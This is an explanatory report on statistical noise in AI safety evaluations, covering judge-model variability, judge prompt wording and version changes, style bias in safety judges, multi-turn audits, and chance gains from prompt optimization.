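At the higher of Larsen's two rates, 3.61%, regrading the chatbot team's 400 answers would change about 14 verdicts but typically move the harmful share by only about one point. At the lower rate, the share would typically move by a third of a point. The team's standard error of 1.74 points already includes this noise, because every verdict was a random draw.

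In the paired version of the example, 24 of the 400 verdicts differed between the old and new prompts. Regrading alone, which changed 14 verdicts, could account for more than half that number. A list of requests that the new prompt "fixed" would therefore be an unreliable guide to its effect. The evidence for the gain is that 18 verdicts changed towards harmless and only 6 towards harmful. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 2% of the time.

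Several studies have found that judge noise has little effect on large comparisons. *MTMCS-Bench* (Liu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests how models handle conversations about images in which a harmful purpose emerges over several turns. When the judge scored the same safety responses three times, the spread was very small for most models and minor compared with the gaps between models. In Ayyagari's experiment, the main judge's top one, top three and top five models were the same in all ten runs. No judge's overall verdict on whether a model beat the reference changed between runs.

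Ayyagari also compared judge noise with the noise from the choice of prompts. The ten models form nine neighbouring pairs in the Arena-Hard ranking. With Gemini as the judge, the limited number of prompts alone left the order of six pairs uncertain. Judge noise alone left three uncertain, and the two together still left six. Across all the judges and both tests, judge noise never added more than one uncertain pair. For comparisons like these, a team with money for more verdicts should generally spend it on new prompts rather than on regrading old ones.

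Averaging helps less when the true difference is small. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for German public-sector uses, had its judge score 200 items per task ten times. The 95% confidence intervals for the average scores were 0.009 to 0.021 wide. That was narrow enough to separate strong models from weak ones, but about as wide as the typical gap between adjacent models in the ranking. A component swap usually compares two versions of the same system, whose scores are more likely to be close together than far apart.

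One near-tie in Ayyagari's data tests the formula. On AlpacaEval 2, Gemini gave Llama 4 Maverick a win rate of 39.6% and Llama 3.3 70B one of 39.3%. With a flip rate of 5.3% and 805 prompts, judge noise gives the difference a standard deviation of 0.8 points, so the order should reverse in a little over a third of runs, and it reversed in four of ten. Even Claude Haiku 4.5, a judge that changed about one verdict in 800, kept changing its top five on Arena-Hard because the models in fifth and sixth place were nearly tied.

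Short tests are also vulnerable to judge noise. At a flip rate of 5%, it moves a score by about 1.1 points on a 400-item test and by about 3.5 points on a 40-item test. Some published safety tests have 40 items. Tests made up of borderline items also have a higher flip rate. For the closely matched answers in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, it took 11 verdicts per pair for the majority to match the 50-verdict majority 95% of the time. The least stable pairs needed 15 verdicts.

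Poorly specified items also make scores less consistent, because the judge lacks context it needs. In a third test, MT-Bench, Ayyagari's judges scored answers to follow-up questions without seeing the first part of the conversation. With Gemini as the judge, the result of which of two models did better flipped in 7.5% of cases on these items, compared with 5.4% on the opening questions.

### Letting the system answer again

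Larsen measured the combined variation in answers and verdicts by sending 876 harmful requests to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every request under 20 sampling configurations (four temperatures with five random seeds each), which produced 70,080 responses. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of requests received more than one label across the 20 configurations. Part of that variation comes from the deliberate changes in temperature. When the temperature was fixed and only the seed changed, 5% to 12% of requests changed label over five seeds at temperature zero, and 13% to 24% did so at temperature 1.0.

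Responses look less stable with three labels than with only two, harmful and safe. Across all 20 configurations, an average of 24.9% of requests flipped with three labels. The average fell to 17.8% when Larsen counted partial compliance as harmful, and to 11.4% when it counted as safe. The way partial compliance is counted therefore affects the noise in a safety score as well as its level.

Larsen also measured how often a single response agrees with the majority of five. For Llama 3.1 8B, it agreed for 98.7% of requests at temperature zero and 90.3% at temperature 1.0. These figures slightly overstate agreement, because the single response was one of the five.

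The totals are much steadier than the individual verdicts. Larsen's figures for temperature 1.0 imply that roughly 10% of pairs of responses to the same request disagree. If the flips are independent, the refusal rate over all 876 requests would typically change by about one percentage point between runs. On a test of 100 requests, it would change by about three points, which is as much as the chatbot team's gain.

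A test's noise also depends on its subject. Requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable in Larsen's data. For 89% of them, fewer than 16 of the 20 responses received the same label. None of the 15 requests about self-harm was that unstable. Larsen suggests that the models had clear training on self-harm but lacked a clear basis for judging whether reproducing copyrighted text was harmful. The categories are rough because Larsen sorted the requests by keyword, but the contrast is large enough that a team shouldn't use a noise estimate from a test on a different subject. The models Larsen tested are also much smaller than today's leading systems, which may be more or less consistent.

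When answers vary between runs, a team that retests only the requests that failed should expect fewer failures the second time, even if it has changed nothing. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Suppose 20 of the chatbot's 400 requests always draw a harmful answer and another 40 do so 30% of the time. One test will find about 32 failures, 20 from the first group and 12 from the second. If the team retests only those 32 requests, it should expect about 24 failures. If it had rewritten the system prompt between the two tests, the new prompt would have seemed to fix a quarter of the known problems.

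*EMPATH* (2026), a safety benchmark for emotional-support chatbots, includes low single-run scores that rose when the test was repeated. GPT-5.5 scored 6 for detecting a crisis in the original run but averaged 9.4 over five runs. A Claude Opus model scored 6 for referring the user to a professional and then averaged 9.3. A developer who added a safety instruction in response to either low score would probably have seen a large improvement whether or not the instruction worked. Some low scores may still reflect real problems, so a developer should repeat the test before making the change.

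All of these repeats use the same trained model, so they don't measure any noise from training. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) reports surprising variation in safety results even after seemingly inconsequential changes to the fine-tuning set-up.

### Splitting the noise when an agent does the work

Agents, which carry out tasks instead of just answering questions, can add more sources of variation. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes an evaluation of coding agents that build web pages. The agent writes the code, then a browser renders the page, carries out a planned list of clicks and other actions, and records what happens. A judge model then scores the code and frames from the recording against a checklist. The Qwen researchers measured how much the score varied at each stage.

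The results are in Elo points, a rating scale from chess on which a 10-point lead means winning about 51% of the time. For Claude Opus 4.7, generating new pages produced a standard deviation of 10.4 points, while judging produced 8.5. For a Qwen model, judging and rendering were the main sources of variation. Identical code can render differently, for example if the browser captures an animation at a different moment.

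The split shows which stage is worth repeating. If the two sources of noise for Claude are independent, their combined standard deviation is 13.4 points. Judging the same set of pages four times would reduce this only to 11.2, because the generation noise would remain. Generating four sets of pages and judging each once would reduce it to 6.7, because this averages out both sources. Repeating the rendering and judging would help more for the Qwen model than for Claude, and it might be cheaper than running the agent again. These figures come from a web design test, so they illustrate the method better than they predict the noise in a safety test for agents.

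### Repeating a whole safety audit

Gautam and colleagues repeated every stage of a multi-turn safety test. Their tool, SimpleAudit, is for organisations such as Norwegian public agencies, which may need to compare models when no labelled safety test exists in their language. The judge grades each conversation on a five-step severity scale, and the researchers convert the grades to a score from 0 to 100, where higher is safer.

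To separate the effects of the system under test, the auditor and the judge, the study varied the model in each role. The systems under test had 4, 9 or 35 billion parameters, and each came in a normal version and an "abliterated" one, modified to remove its tendency to refuse. Auditors and judges ranged from 4 to 122 billion parameters and were always at least as large as the system under test. Every combination ran ten times on eight Norwegian scenarios. The tool passed a basic check, in which a randomly chosen run of a normal model scored higher than a run of its abliterated version at least 89% of the time with the two larger judges and auditors.

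The researchers then estimated how strongly each role affected the score, using partial η². This statistic divides the variation linked to one factor by that variation plus the unexplained variation, so the values for different factors don't have to add up to one. The values were 0.52 for the system under test, 0.28 for the auditor and 0.25 for the judge. But those figures include the abliterated models, which differ from the normal models far more than most components differ from their replacements. Among the normal models alone, the values were 0.86 for the system under test, 0.73 for the auditor and 0.69 for the judge. When the systems are more alike, the choice of auditor and judge matters almost as much as the choice of system.

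Gautam and colleagues also asked how many runs it takes to get a stable score. They drew random subsets from each set of ten runs and compared each subset's average with the average of all ten. For the normal models, the score from a single run typically differed from the ten-run average by 8.3 points on any one scenario, and the average of nine runs differed by 0.9 points. They conclude that scores settle to within about one point by the tenth run.

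That conclusion is too optimistic, because the nine runs are also part of the ten-run reference. Leaving out one run always moves the average by exactly one ninth of that run's distance from the ten-run average, so a ninefold fall, here from 8.3 to 0.9, would appear however noisy the runs were. The same ratio appears when the researchers apply their method to Petri, an auditing tool from Anthropic, where the typical distance for normal models falls from 0.38 to 0.04 on a ten-point scale. A fairer estimate uses the rule that averaging ten independent runs divides the noise by √10. On that basis, a ten-run average would typically be almost 3 points away from the long-run score for a single scenario.

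Averaging over scenarios reduces the noise further, but a case study in the same paper shows that a lot can remain. The researchers tested a Norwegian model, Borealis, on 36 scenarios. The overall score had a standard deviation between runs of 4.4 points for the 12-billion-parameter version and 5.0 points for the 27-billion-parameter version. The standard error of the difference between the two would be 6.7 points with one run of each and 2.1 points with ten, so the measured gap of 1.4 points could easily be chance. Detecting a true gain of 3 points with 80% power would take about 39 runs of each version. But Borealis beat Google's Gemma 3 by between 6 and 14 points at the three larger sizes, and ten runs were enough to establish that on these scenarios.

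### Why judge offsets may cancel and auditor effects do not

Gautam and colleagues expect a strict judge to lower both systems' scores by similar amounts, so that most of its strictness cancels out of the difference. They base this on how the judges disagreed. The two larger local judges often gave a different grade from GPT-5, which served as the reference, but usually by only one step. They gave a low or pass grade to only about 10% of the conversations that GPT-5 had graded critical or high in severity. GPT-5 did the same to 4% of its own severe cases when it graded the conversations again. The smallest judge did so for 44%, so the argument doesn't extend to weak judges. Gautam and colleagues did not measure how much of the judges' effect actually cancels out of the differences.

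The auditor affects scores differently because it changes what the systems do. A weak auditor may never push hard enough to expose a problem, in which case a safe system and a less safe one both score well. A very strong auditor may make both fail. If it lowers scores of 80 and 70 to 32 and 30, the difference shrinks from 10 points to 2, and subtracting one score from the other can't recover the rest.

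When the researchers used GPT-5 as the auditor, the normal models' scores bunched together in a narrow band. The researchers therefore recommend an auditor whose ability suits the systems under test, even though a stronger one would find more failures. Rerunning the test does not reveal a badly matched auditor, because the auditor may hide the same real gain every time.

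## Changing the judge while the answers stay fixed

Researchers can isolate the judge's influence by storing a set of answers and grading them with several judges, or with one judge under several prompts. Because the answers don't change, any difference in the share graded harmful comes from the judge or its prompt. These experiments show how large a false gain a team could record if it changed its judge between two tests. They also matter to a team that keeps the same judge, because another reasonable judge might have found a smaller gain, or none.

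### Rewording the judge's prompt

Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, wrote 12 prompts for a single judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6. All 12 defined an answer as harmful if it gave specific, actionable information that would enable the behaviour described in the request. In half of the prompts, Zhang told the judge to break each answer into separate claims and check them one by one, and in the other half to give one overall assessment. Zhang also varied whether the judge was given an expert persona, and wrote each of the four combinations in three wordings that were meant to be equivalent.

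Six models had each answered the 400 requests in HarmBench, a public safety test, once. The judge then graded all the answers under every prompt:

| Model whose answers were graded | Lowest harmful rate | Highest harmful rate | Swing across 12 prompts, in points (95% interval) | Largest swing from rewording alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.3% | 37.5% | 24.2 (20.4–28.7) | 20.1 |
| GLM-5 | 7.9% | 26.6% | 18.6 (15.3–22.9) | 14.6 |
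| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.8% | 21.9% | 17.1 (13.9–21.2) | 13.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9% | 17.7% | 13.8 (11.0–17.7) | 10.7 |
| MiniMax M2 | 0.0% | 4.2% | 4.2 (2.9–6.5) | 3.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2% | 5.2% | 2.1 (0.8–3.6) | 2.1 |

Most of the swing came from rewording. In one group of prompts, the judge was "a senior AI safety evaluator" in the first wording and "a seasoned content safety specialist" in the third, and DeepSeek V3's harmful rate rose from 15.3% to 33.3% between them. The third wording gave the highest rates for most models in all four groups, and Zhang suggests it made the judge stricter. If the chatbot team had tidied up its judge's prompt between its two tests, the rewording alone could have produced a 3-point gain or hidden one several times larger.

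The effect was concentrated in copyright requests. Their harmful rate moved by 39.6 points across the 12 prompts, while no other category moved by more than 5.4 points and harassment did not move at all. Copyright requests make up a quarter of HarmBench, so a swing of that size shifts the average for the whole test by about ten points, and the six models' average rate moved by about twelve in total. Copyright verdicts were also the least stable in Larsen's repeat runs. A team whose test leaves out copyright should therefore see much smaller swings, although a 5-point swing would still be larger than the chatbot's gain.

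GPT-4.1's rate barely moved, possibly because few of its answers were borderline, though Zhang did not test this. Zhang also ran each prompt only once, so judge noise could account for some of the 2.1 points. The contrast with DeepSeek V3 shows that the effect of rewording a judge prompt depends on the answers being graded, so a judge prompt has no fixed margin of error.

The ranking of the models was steadier than their scores. Zhang compared the rankings from each pair of prompts using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The average was 0.89. DeepSeek V3 had the highest harmful rate under every prompt.

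Zhang's rates also show that the measured gain from a swap depends on the judge prompt, even when a team uses the same prompt before and after. Replacing DeepSeek V3 with GLM-5 would lower the harmful rate by 5.0 to 15.3 points, depending on which of the 12 prompts the team used. Replacing GLM-5 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 would lower it by 2.1 to 7.2 points under the six prompts that check separate claims, and the team would credit the swap. Under the six that ask for an overall assessment, the result would range from a fall of 1.2 points to a rise of 1.8, so the same swap would look useless or slightly harmful. (Claude Sonnet 4.6 was also the judge, so it may have treated its own answers differently.) Two versions of one chatbot would probably differ less than two models do, so the prompt would have less effect on the measured gain, but the gain would also be smaller.

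Zhang had no human labels for these answers, so the experiment shows that the prompts disagree but not whether 13.3% or 37.5% is closer to the truth for DeepSeek V3.

### Changing the definition of harm

Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* that judges often don't follow their instructions closely, even though small changes of wording matter so much. The researchers gave 13 judges new definitions of safety and compared their verdicts with human labels. Under one definition, every mention of self-harm was safe and every mention of sexual content was unsafe. Under another, any mention of a listed topic was unsafe, even neutral information such as where to find help.

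On a test in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, the judges should have changed more than 15% of their verdicts to follow the new definitions. They changed about 5% on average, and their accuracy fell by up to 15 points. Removing the definition made almost no difference to their accuracy under the original policy, which suggests that they were relying on what they learned in training.

The judges seem to have been able to apply the new rules. When Alloula and colleagues kept the rules but replaced the labels "safe" and "unsafe" with "1" and "2", the judges changed more than twice as many verdicts. Most also applied an absurd policy, under which only ball sports were unsafe, without difficulty. They had difficulty mainly when the instructions conflicted with what they had learned about safety.

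These results are compatible with Zhang's. Rewording a prompt may move a judge's threshold slightly, which changes its verdicts on borderline answers, whereas following a new definition requires it to reverse verdicts that its training has made it confident about. No experiment has tested this explanation directly, and the two papers used different judges and tasks. Alloula and colleagues mainly asked the judges to classify users' requests, though they found a similar pattern for models' answers.

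A judge that fails to apply a new policy can hide a real gain. Suppose the chatbot's owner launches a version for children and decides that it must not discuss alcohol. The team adds this rule to both the system prompt and the judge's definition of harm. If the judge still passes friendly advice about wine, the measured harmful share will be low both before and after the change, so the measured gain will shrink or vanish even if the new system prompt works perfectly.

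### When verdicts change but the total does not

Zhang did not rerun the judge with unchanged prompts, so the experiment can't separate a prompt's effect from judge noise. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, separated the two on Arena-Hard, a test of general answer quality. For each of 500 prompts, GPT-4.1 compared fixed answers from two models using eight sets of instructions, and Yorke repeated every set unchanged.

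With the default instructions, running the judge again changed the result (a win, loss or tie) on 21.2% of prompts. Telling the judge to put accuracy first changed 26.9% of results, 6.7 points more than the average for unchanged repeats of the two sets of instructions, but moved the overall score by only half a point. Asking for a verdict without reasoning changed 41.6% of results, 28.2 points more than unchanged repeats did, and lowered the score by 4.1 points. Most of those changes were wins or losses that became ties. Those instructions also left out several other steps, so the missing reasoning may not be the only cause.

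Yorke also replaced the judge model. Switching from GPT-4.1 to Gemini 2.5 Flash moved the overall score by less than 0.2 points but changed 38.3% of the results, about 19 percentage points more than a repeat with GPT-4.1 did. Switching to Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed 35.0% of them and lowered the score by 4 points.

Cohen's kappa is a common measure of agreement between judges, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Yorke found values between 0.435 and 0.549 for pairs of different judge models, considerably lower than the 0.763 for two runs of GPT-4.1 with unchanged instructions.

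If safety verdicts behave the same way, the chatbot team might still see a 3-point fall under a new judge, but find that the new system prompt appeared to have fixed different requests. Yorke chose two models with almost equal scores, which makes changed results more common, and had essentially no human labels to show which verdicts were right.

Zhang ran a smaller comparison of judge models on the HarmBench answers. GLM-5 gave an average harmful rate of 14.2%, compared with 7.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 8.6% for MiniMax M2. But GLM-5 received all of the prompts in the third wording, which had also raised the rates when Claude was the judge, so it's unclear how much of the gap comes from the model and how much from the wording.

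### Why more test items do not remove judge error

Messing measured how much each part of the evaluation adds to the uncertainty of a safety score. The data came from AILuminate, a safety test by the industry group MLCommons. Four models answered 36 demonstration prompts, which gave 141 usable answers. Three judge models graded each answer under several prompt wordings. About 94% of the verdicts were "safe", so most of the disagreement concerned a small number of borderline answers.

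The uncertainty of the average score depends on the number of answers (*N*), judges (*M*) and judge-prompt wordings (*V*). Leaving out the smaller terms, Messing's formula is

variance of the average = item variance/*N* + judge variance/*M* + item-by-judge variance/(*N* × *M*) + prompt-by-judge variance/(*V* × *M*).

Item variance comes from some answers being more harmful than others. Judge variance measures how much the judges differ in overall strictness. The item-by-judge term covers disagreements about particular answers, such as when one judge is strict about medical advice and another about insults. The prompt-by-judge term covers cases where rewording the prompt changes the strictness of some judges more than others.

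| Source of uncertainty | Share of the variance of the average | Does it shrink with more items? |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between judges | 43.8% | No |
| Differences between items | 20.8% | Yes |
| Item-by-judge disagreement | 16.7% | Yes |
| Prompt-by-judge disagreement | 12.4% | No |

The two terms that don't contain *N* make up 56.2% of the variance. Even an unlimited number of items would therefore reduce the standard error by only about a quarter.

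Using more judges reduces the standard error because *M* divides every term that involves them. Messing projected the standard error and cost of several designs from the same data. Compared with grading the 141 answers once, with one judge and one prompt, using three judges and three prompts would cut the standard error by 49%, but it would cost nine times as much because each answer would need nine verdicts. Using five prompts, three judges and eight repeats of each verdict would cost 120 times as much and reduce the error by only another 5%. A team that can't afford extra verdicts could grade fewer answers with more judges, which would lower the error by about 9% at no additional cost.

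The wording of the judge's prompt had almost no effect on average, contributing less than 0.5% of the variance. This doesn't necessarily contradict Zhang's result, because the two analyses measure different things. Messing's figure covers only a wording's effect on all the judges alike, and effects that differed between judges count towards the 12.4%. Messing's test also had few borderline answers, and in Zhang's experiment the two models with the lowest harmful rates were the least affected by rewording. A team would need to try a few wordings on its own test to know whether either result applies.

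These percentages describe the uncertainty of a single safety score, but a team crediting a safety gain to a swapped component needs the uncertainty of the difference between two scores. If the same judges grade both versions, much of the largest share of the uncertainty cancels out in that difference. Messing's analysis does not measure whether a judge is stricter towards one version than the other, so the 49% reduction may not carry over to a measured gain. If a different judge grades each version, nothing cancels, and a gain of a few points could vanish or reverse once a full panel has graded both.

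Larger samples can make the problem worse by creating false confidence. Messing also analysed 4,676 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Messing calculated ordinary 95% confidence intervals using one judge and one prompt, then checked how often they contained the average result from the full set of judges and prompts. With samples of 2,000 comparisons, the intervals contained that average only 78% of the time, less often than with smaller samples, because they had narrowed around one judge's verdict.

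Averaging over three judges and five prompts also raised the verdicts' agreement with people's votes from 67.0% to 72.5%. The AILuminate analysis had no human benchmark. It shows how to make a safety score more stable, but a stable score can still be wrong if the judges share a mistake.

### Replacing a judge with its newer version

A team may also change its judge by installing the latest version of the same model. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, tested three such updates using models with public weights, so that nothing else could change unnoticed. They preregistered their methods and planned analyses before collecting the judges' scores. Because the judges scored research proposals based on submissions to machine-learning conferences, the results show how judge updates can fail, but not how often safety judges fail in these ways.

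Zhang and Yang treat a score as the result of three steps. The judge assesses several qualities of a proposal, combines them using some set of weights, and converts the total into a number on the scoring scale. An update can shift all the scores up or down, change the weights so that some proposals swap places, or flatten the conversion so that different proposals receive the same number. Each of the three updates mainly showed one of these failures:

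| Judge update | Main failure | Average change in score, in standard deviations | Share of the top 30% of proposals that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | Shifted scale | 0.33 more lenient | 37% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | Changed order | 0.11 stricter (could be chance) | 39% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | Lost resolution | 0.45 more lenient | 59% |

Some proposals would have left the top 30% even without an update, because a judge's scores vary from run to run. The updates increased this turnover by 12 percentage points for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral, compared with rerunning the unchanged judge.

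When each version of a system has a different judge, a shift in the scoring scale can create a false gain or hide a real one. Grading both sets of answers with the new judge would remove most of this error. Converting the old scores with a formula is less reliable. For both Qwen and Gemma, even a formula fitted to the whole main pool of proposals explained less than 8% of the variation in how individual scores changed.

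Even if one judge grades both versions, replacing that judge can change the size of the measured gain, or turn it into a loss if the new judge ranks the versions in the opposite order. The new Gemma model was 0.80 standard deviations stricter on the proposals that human reviewers had rated lowest, and 0.43 more lenient on those they had rated highest. These changes nearly cancelled in the overall average, but the gap between weak and strong proposals grew by about 1.2 standard deviations. A component change that turned weak proposals into strong ones would therefore look much more successful under the new judge.

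A judge that gives nearly every answer the same score can hide a real gain. The new Mistral model gave 93% of the proposals in the main pool the same score, and 86% of pairs were tied. Its final scores carried little information, even though it still wrote specific comments about each proposal and its lists of defects still separated sound proposals from flawed ones. Rewording the prompt restored part of the spread in scores. The same model could still tell good work from bad on a separate set of code-review tasks, so a general reputation as a good judge would not have warned a team about this failure. A safety team whose judge behaved like this would see almost equal scores before and after any swap, and might wrongly conclude that the swap had done nothing.

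An update can also improve the judge. Zhang and Yang measured how far apart each judge placed sound and flawed proposals, in standard deviations. Between the older and newer versions, the distance grew from 1.88 to 3.17 for Qwen and from 1.00 to 3.92 for Gemma, but fell from 0.73 to 0.24 for Mistral. The human reviews behind the proposals make this more informative than a comparison between judges alone. The results suggest that some real gains would be easier to see with the newer Qwen and Gemma judges.

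Newer judges are not always stricter, though some developers assume they are. In two further comparisons of commercial models, GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4, while DeepSeek's "pro" model was more lenient than its "flash" model. Zhang and Yang also checked whether newer judges gave different scores because they had more information about the proposals' subjects. For Qwen and Gemma, giving the older and newer versions the same factual notes closed almost none of the gap between their scores, and irrelevant notes had about as much effect as relevant ones.

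### Errors that depend on the style of the answer

Grading both versions with the same judge does not protect the comparison if the judge makes different mistakes on each, as the formula for judge error showed. A new system prompt often changes the tone and layout of a chatbot's answers, and both can affect a safety judge's grades.

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested 11 judges on 2,303 pairs of answers that people had compared for safety. In one experiment, they paired answers with copies that differed only by an apology added at the start, so neither version was safer. GPT-4 Turbo still called the apologetic version safer almost every time, with a net preference of up to 98%. Most of the other judges also favoured the apology, but Command R had a net preference of 49% against it, and Command R Plus was almost unaffected.

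In a more realistic experiment, the answers in each pair came from two different models, and Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant added the apology to all of one model's answers. Depending on the judge, this raised that model's win rate by up to 15 points or, with Command R, lowered it by 8. Adding a false claim of authority with an invented source lowered the win rate by up to 8 points. Rewriting the answers to be longer made little difference.

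If the chatbot team's new prompt made the model more apologetic but no less willing to give harmful information, the team would see a false gain with most of these judges and a false loss with Command R. If a prompt made the answers safer but also removed unnecessary apologies, the measured gain could shrink or reverse. These judges are about two years old, and newer ones may respond differently. But larger models were not consistently more resistant than smaller ones, and judges that agreed with people more often were not necessarily less biased by style.

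In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) tested judges that grade one answer at a time, which is closer to how the chatbot team measures its harmful share. They took 100 answers that people had labelled, half harmful and half harmless, and had a language model rewrite them in other styles. A person then labelled the rewritten answers without seeing the judges' verdicts and agreed almost perfectly with the original labels, so the rewriting had changed the answers' style but not whether they were harmful.

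Rewriting the answers as stories affected the judges most. The table shows their error rates before and after. The last column puts those rates into the formula for the measured rate, for a chatbot whose true harmful share is 8% in both styles.

| Judge | Harmful answers missed | Harmless answers flagged | Measured harmful share if the truth is 8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench judge | 12% → 36% | 22% → 14% | 27.3% → 18.0% |
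| ShieldGemma | 50% → 70% | 10% → 4% | 13.2% → 6.1% |
| WildGuard | 2% → 12% | 12% → 6% | 18.9% → 12.6% |
| LLaMA Guard 3 | 4% → 2% | 12% → 18% | 18.7% → 24.4% |

Three of the judges would show a false gain of 6 to 9 points, and the fourth would show a false loss of almost 6. Most of the change comes from false alarms, as the formula predicts for a chatbot whose answers are mostly harmless. These figures are rough because each error rate is based on 50 answers, so a six-point change in an error rate is only three answers. Few teams would have their chatbot answer in the style of a storyteller, and milder changes of style had smaller effects. Rewriting the answers as bullet points slightly improved every judge's accuracy.

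### Checking judges against people on difficult answers

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger et al., ICML 2026) reports the largest check of this kind, with 6,642 human-verified labels. The answers came from four open models responding to harmful requests, which were often altered to get past the models' safeguards. The researchers labelled 2,370 answers themselves and hired trained labellers for the rest. They checked 90 of the hired labellers' assignments and agreed with 95% of the decisions about whether an answer was harmful.

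Another judge had already marked all of these answers as harmful, but the people agreed in only 1,437 cases, or 22%. The researchers then tested four widely used safety judges on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers. On average, the judges were right only slightly more often than the 50% expected from guessing.

Safety judges may still do better than a coin toss in an ordinary test. Schwinn and colleagues labelled only answers that the first judge had flagged, because labelling thousands of plain refusals would have used most of their budget and taught them little. Their sample therefore leaves out most of the easy cases. It also leaves out every harmful answer that the first judge missed, so it can't show how common such misses are. It does show how poorly judges can perform on the answers that decide a close comparison.

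Accuracy also depended on which model wrote the answers. On responses to unaltered requests, the HarmBench judge was right 45% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B and 58% for the larger of two Gemma models. A team that replaced one model with the other could therefore measure a safety gain that isn't real, miss one that is, or get the direction of the change wrong.

The researchers found a reversal of this kind when they compared techniques for testing a model's safeguards. In one example, the technique with the highest reported success rate had the lowest after they corrected for false alarms. It had generated so many answers that the judge had many chances to flag a harmless one. Similarly, a new filter could get undeserved credit if most of the flagged answers it removes are harmless.

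Using several judges is only a partial remedy. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant took the majority verdict of three judges, chosen partly because they had opposite biases. The panel was much less sensitive to style than most single judges, but apologies and the order of the answers still affected it. Schwinn and colleagues found that averaging their judges' scores did not clearly align them with people's ratings. On some kinds of request, the judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong, so adding similar judges would make a false gain look better supported.

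## Swapping system prompts and monitors

A team can replace a system prompt or a monitor without retraining the model, so it can try dozens of versions and keep the one with the best score. Software called a prompt optimizer can automate this search. It has a language model write alternatives to a seed prompt, scores them on labelled examples and returns the winner. Part of the winner's measured gain is luck, as the chatbot team's ten useless prompts showed. To judge a real search, a team needs to know how large the best gain would typically be if no version were better than the seed.

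### The gain that chance alone gives the winner

*Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (Marchenko and Somov, 2026) calculated this chance baseline for three tests. In one, CivilComments, a small Google model, Gemma 3 12B, labels online comments as toxic or harmless, much as a monitor would. The paper compared the seed prompt with 36 alternatives. Optimizers had written 25, and the other 11 were one-line edits that only made the rule for unclear cases stricter or more lenient.

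The score was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of toxic comments flagged and the share of harmless comments passed. Marchenko and Somov calculated it for comments about each of eight groups of people, such as women or Muslims, and used the lowest figure. Researchers often report this "worst-group" score to show whether a system works for everyone.

To find the chance baseline, they drew comments at random from the test, with repeats allowed, to build a new test of the same size. They recalculated each prompt's gain over the seed on this new test and subtracted its gain on the original test, which centres every prompt's gain on zero but keeps the noise. They then recorded the largest of the 36 centred gains. They did this 4,000 times and averaged the recorded gains to get the baseline.

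All the prompts were scored on the same resampled comments, so the method accounts for similar prompts scoring well by chance on the same comments. A formula that assumes independent draws would overstate the baseline in such cases. For the second test, MultiNLI, that formula gives about 2.1 points, and resampling gives 1.4.

| Test | Prompts compared with the seed | Best measured gain (points) | Average best gain from chance | Gain that chance exceeds 5% of the time | p-value |
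|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CivilComments | 36 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 5.0 | 0.74 |
| MultiNLI | 33 | 3.8 | 1.4 | 3.0 | 0.014 |
| Multilingual toxicity | 20 | 3.4 | 1.9 | 4.4 | 0.13 |

On CivilComments, the best of 36 prompts gained 0.019 (1.9 points), less than the 0.027 that the best of 36 would gain on average by chance alone. A report that mentioned only that prompt would have presented it as an improvement.

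The prompts changed the model's behaviour, but mostly by trading one kind of error for another. Most of them significantly changed whichever was lower, the share of toxic comments flagged or the share of harmless comments passed. This lower share rose for 14 prompts and fell for 17. No prompt significantly raised balanced accuracy over the whole test, and five lowered it.

A search can also find real gains, as it did on MultiNLI, a task that involves judging whether one sentence contradicts another. The best gain there was 2.7 times the chance baseline, and two prompts were significantly better than the seed after correction for the number of comparisons.

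The third test covers toxic comments in six languages. The seed prompt did worst in Amharic, where one optimized prompt raised balanced accuracy by 6.1 points (95% interval 2.3 to 10.1). But German dropped by about 3 points and became the worst language, so the worst-group score rose by only 2.4 points, which was not significant. A team that tracks only its worst-group score can therefore miss a real gain in the category it set out to fix.

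Marchenko and Somov also checked whether differences between prompts recurred on new examples. They split each test in half 100 times and looked for pairs of prompts whose worst-group scores clearly differed on one half. The same prompt was ahead on the other half in 60% of these cases for CivilComments, 82% for MultiNLI and 87% for multilingual toxicity, compared with 50% expected by chance. Scores averaged over all the groups were more reliable, with the same prompt ahead in 89% to 97% of cases.

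Testing a selected candidate on fresh data removes the advantage it gained by luck. In 12 optimizer runs on the multilingual test, the highest-scoring unused candidate seemed 2.1 points better, on average, than the prompt the optimizer had returned. When the researchers chose the candidate on one half of the data and measured it on the other, it scored 0.1 points worse than the returned prompt.

Optimized prompts changed about twice as many of the model's answers as one-line edits did, so their measured gains were noisier. A team that estimates noise from small edits will therefore underestimate the noise in the measured gain from a full rewrite.

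### When prompts differ by more than the noise

Prompt searches work well on some tasks and fail on others. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *p1*, explain this by splitting the spread of measured scores into two parts. Suppose *N* system prompts each produce *M* answers to a request, and prompt *i* has a true success rate *pᵢ*. Then

expected variance of measured scores = (1 − 1/*N*) × average of *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)/*M* + variance of the true rates.

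The first part is sampling noise, which shrinks as the number of answers grows. The second is the real difference between prompts.

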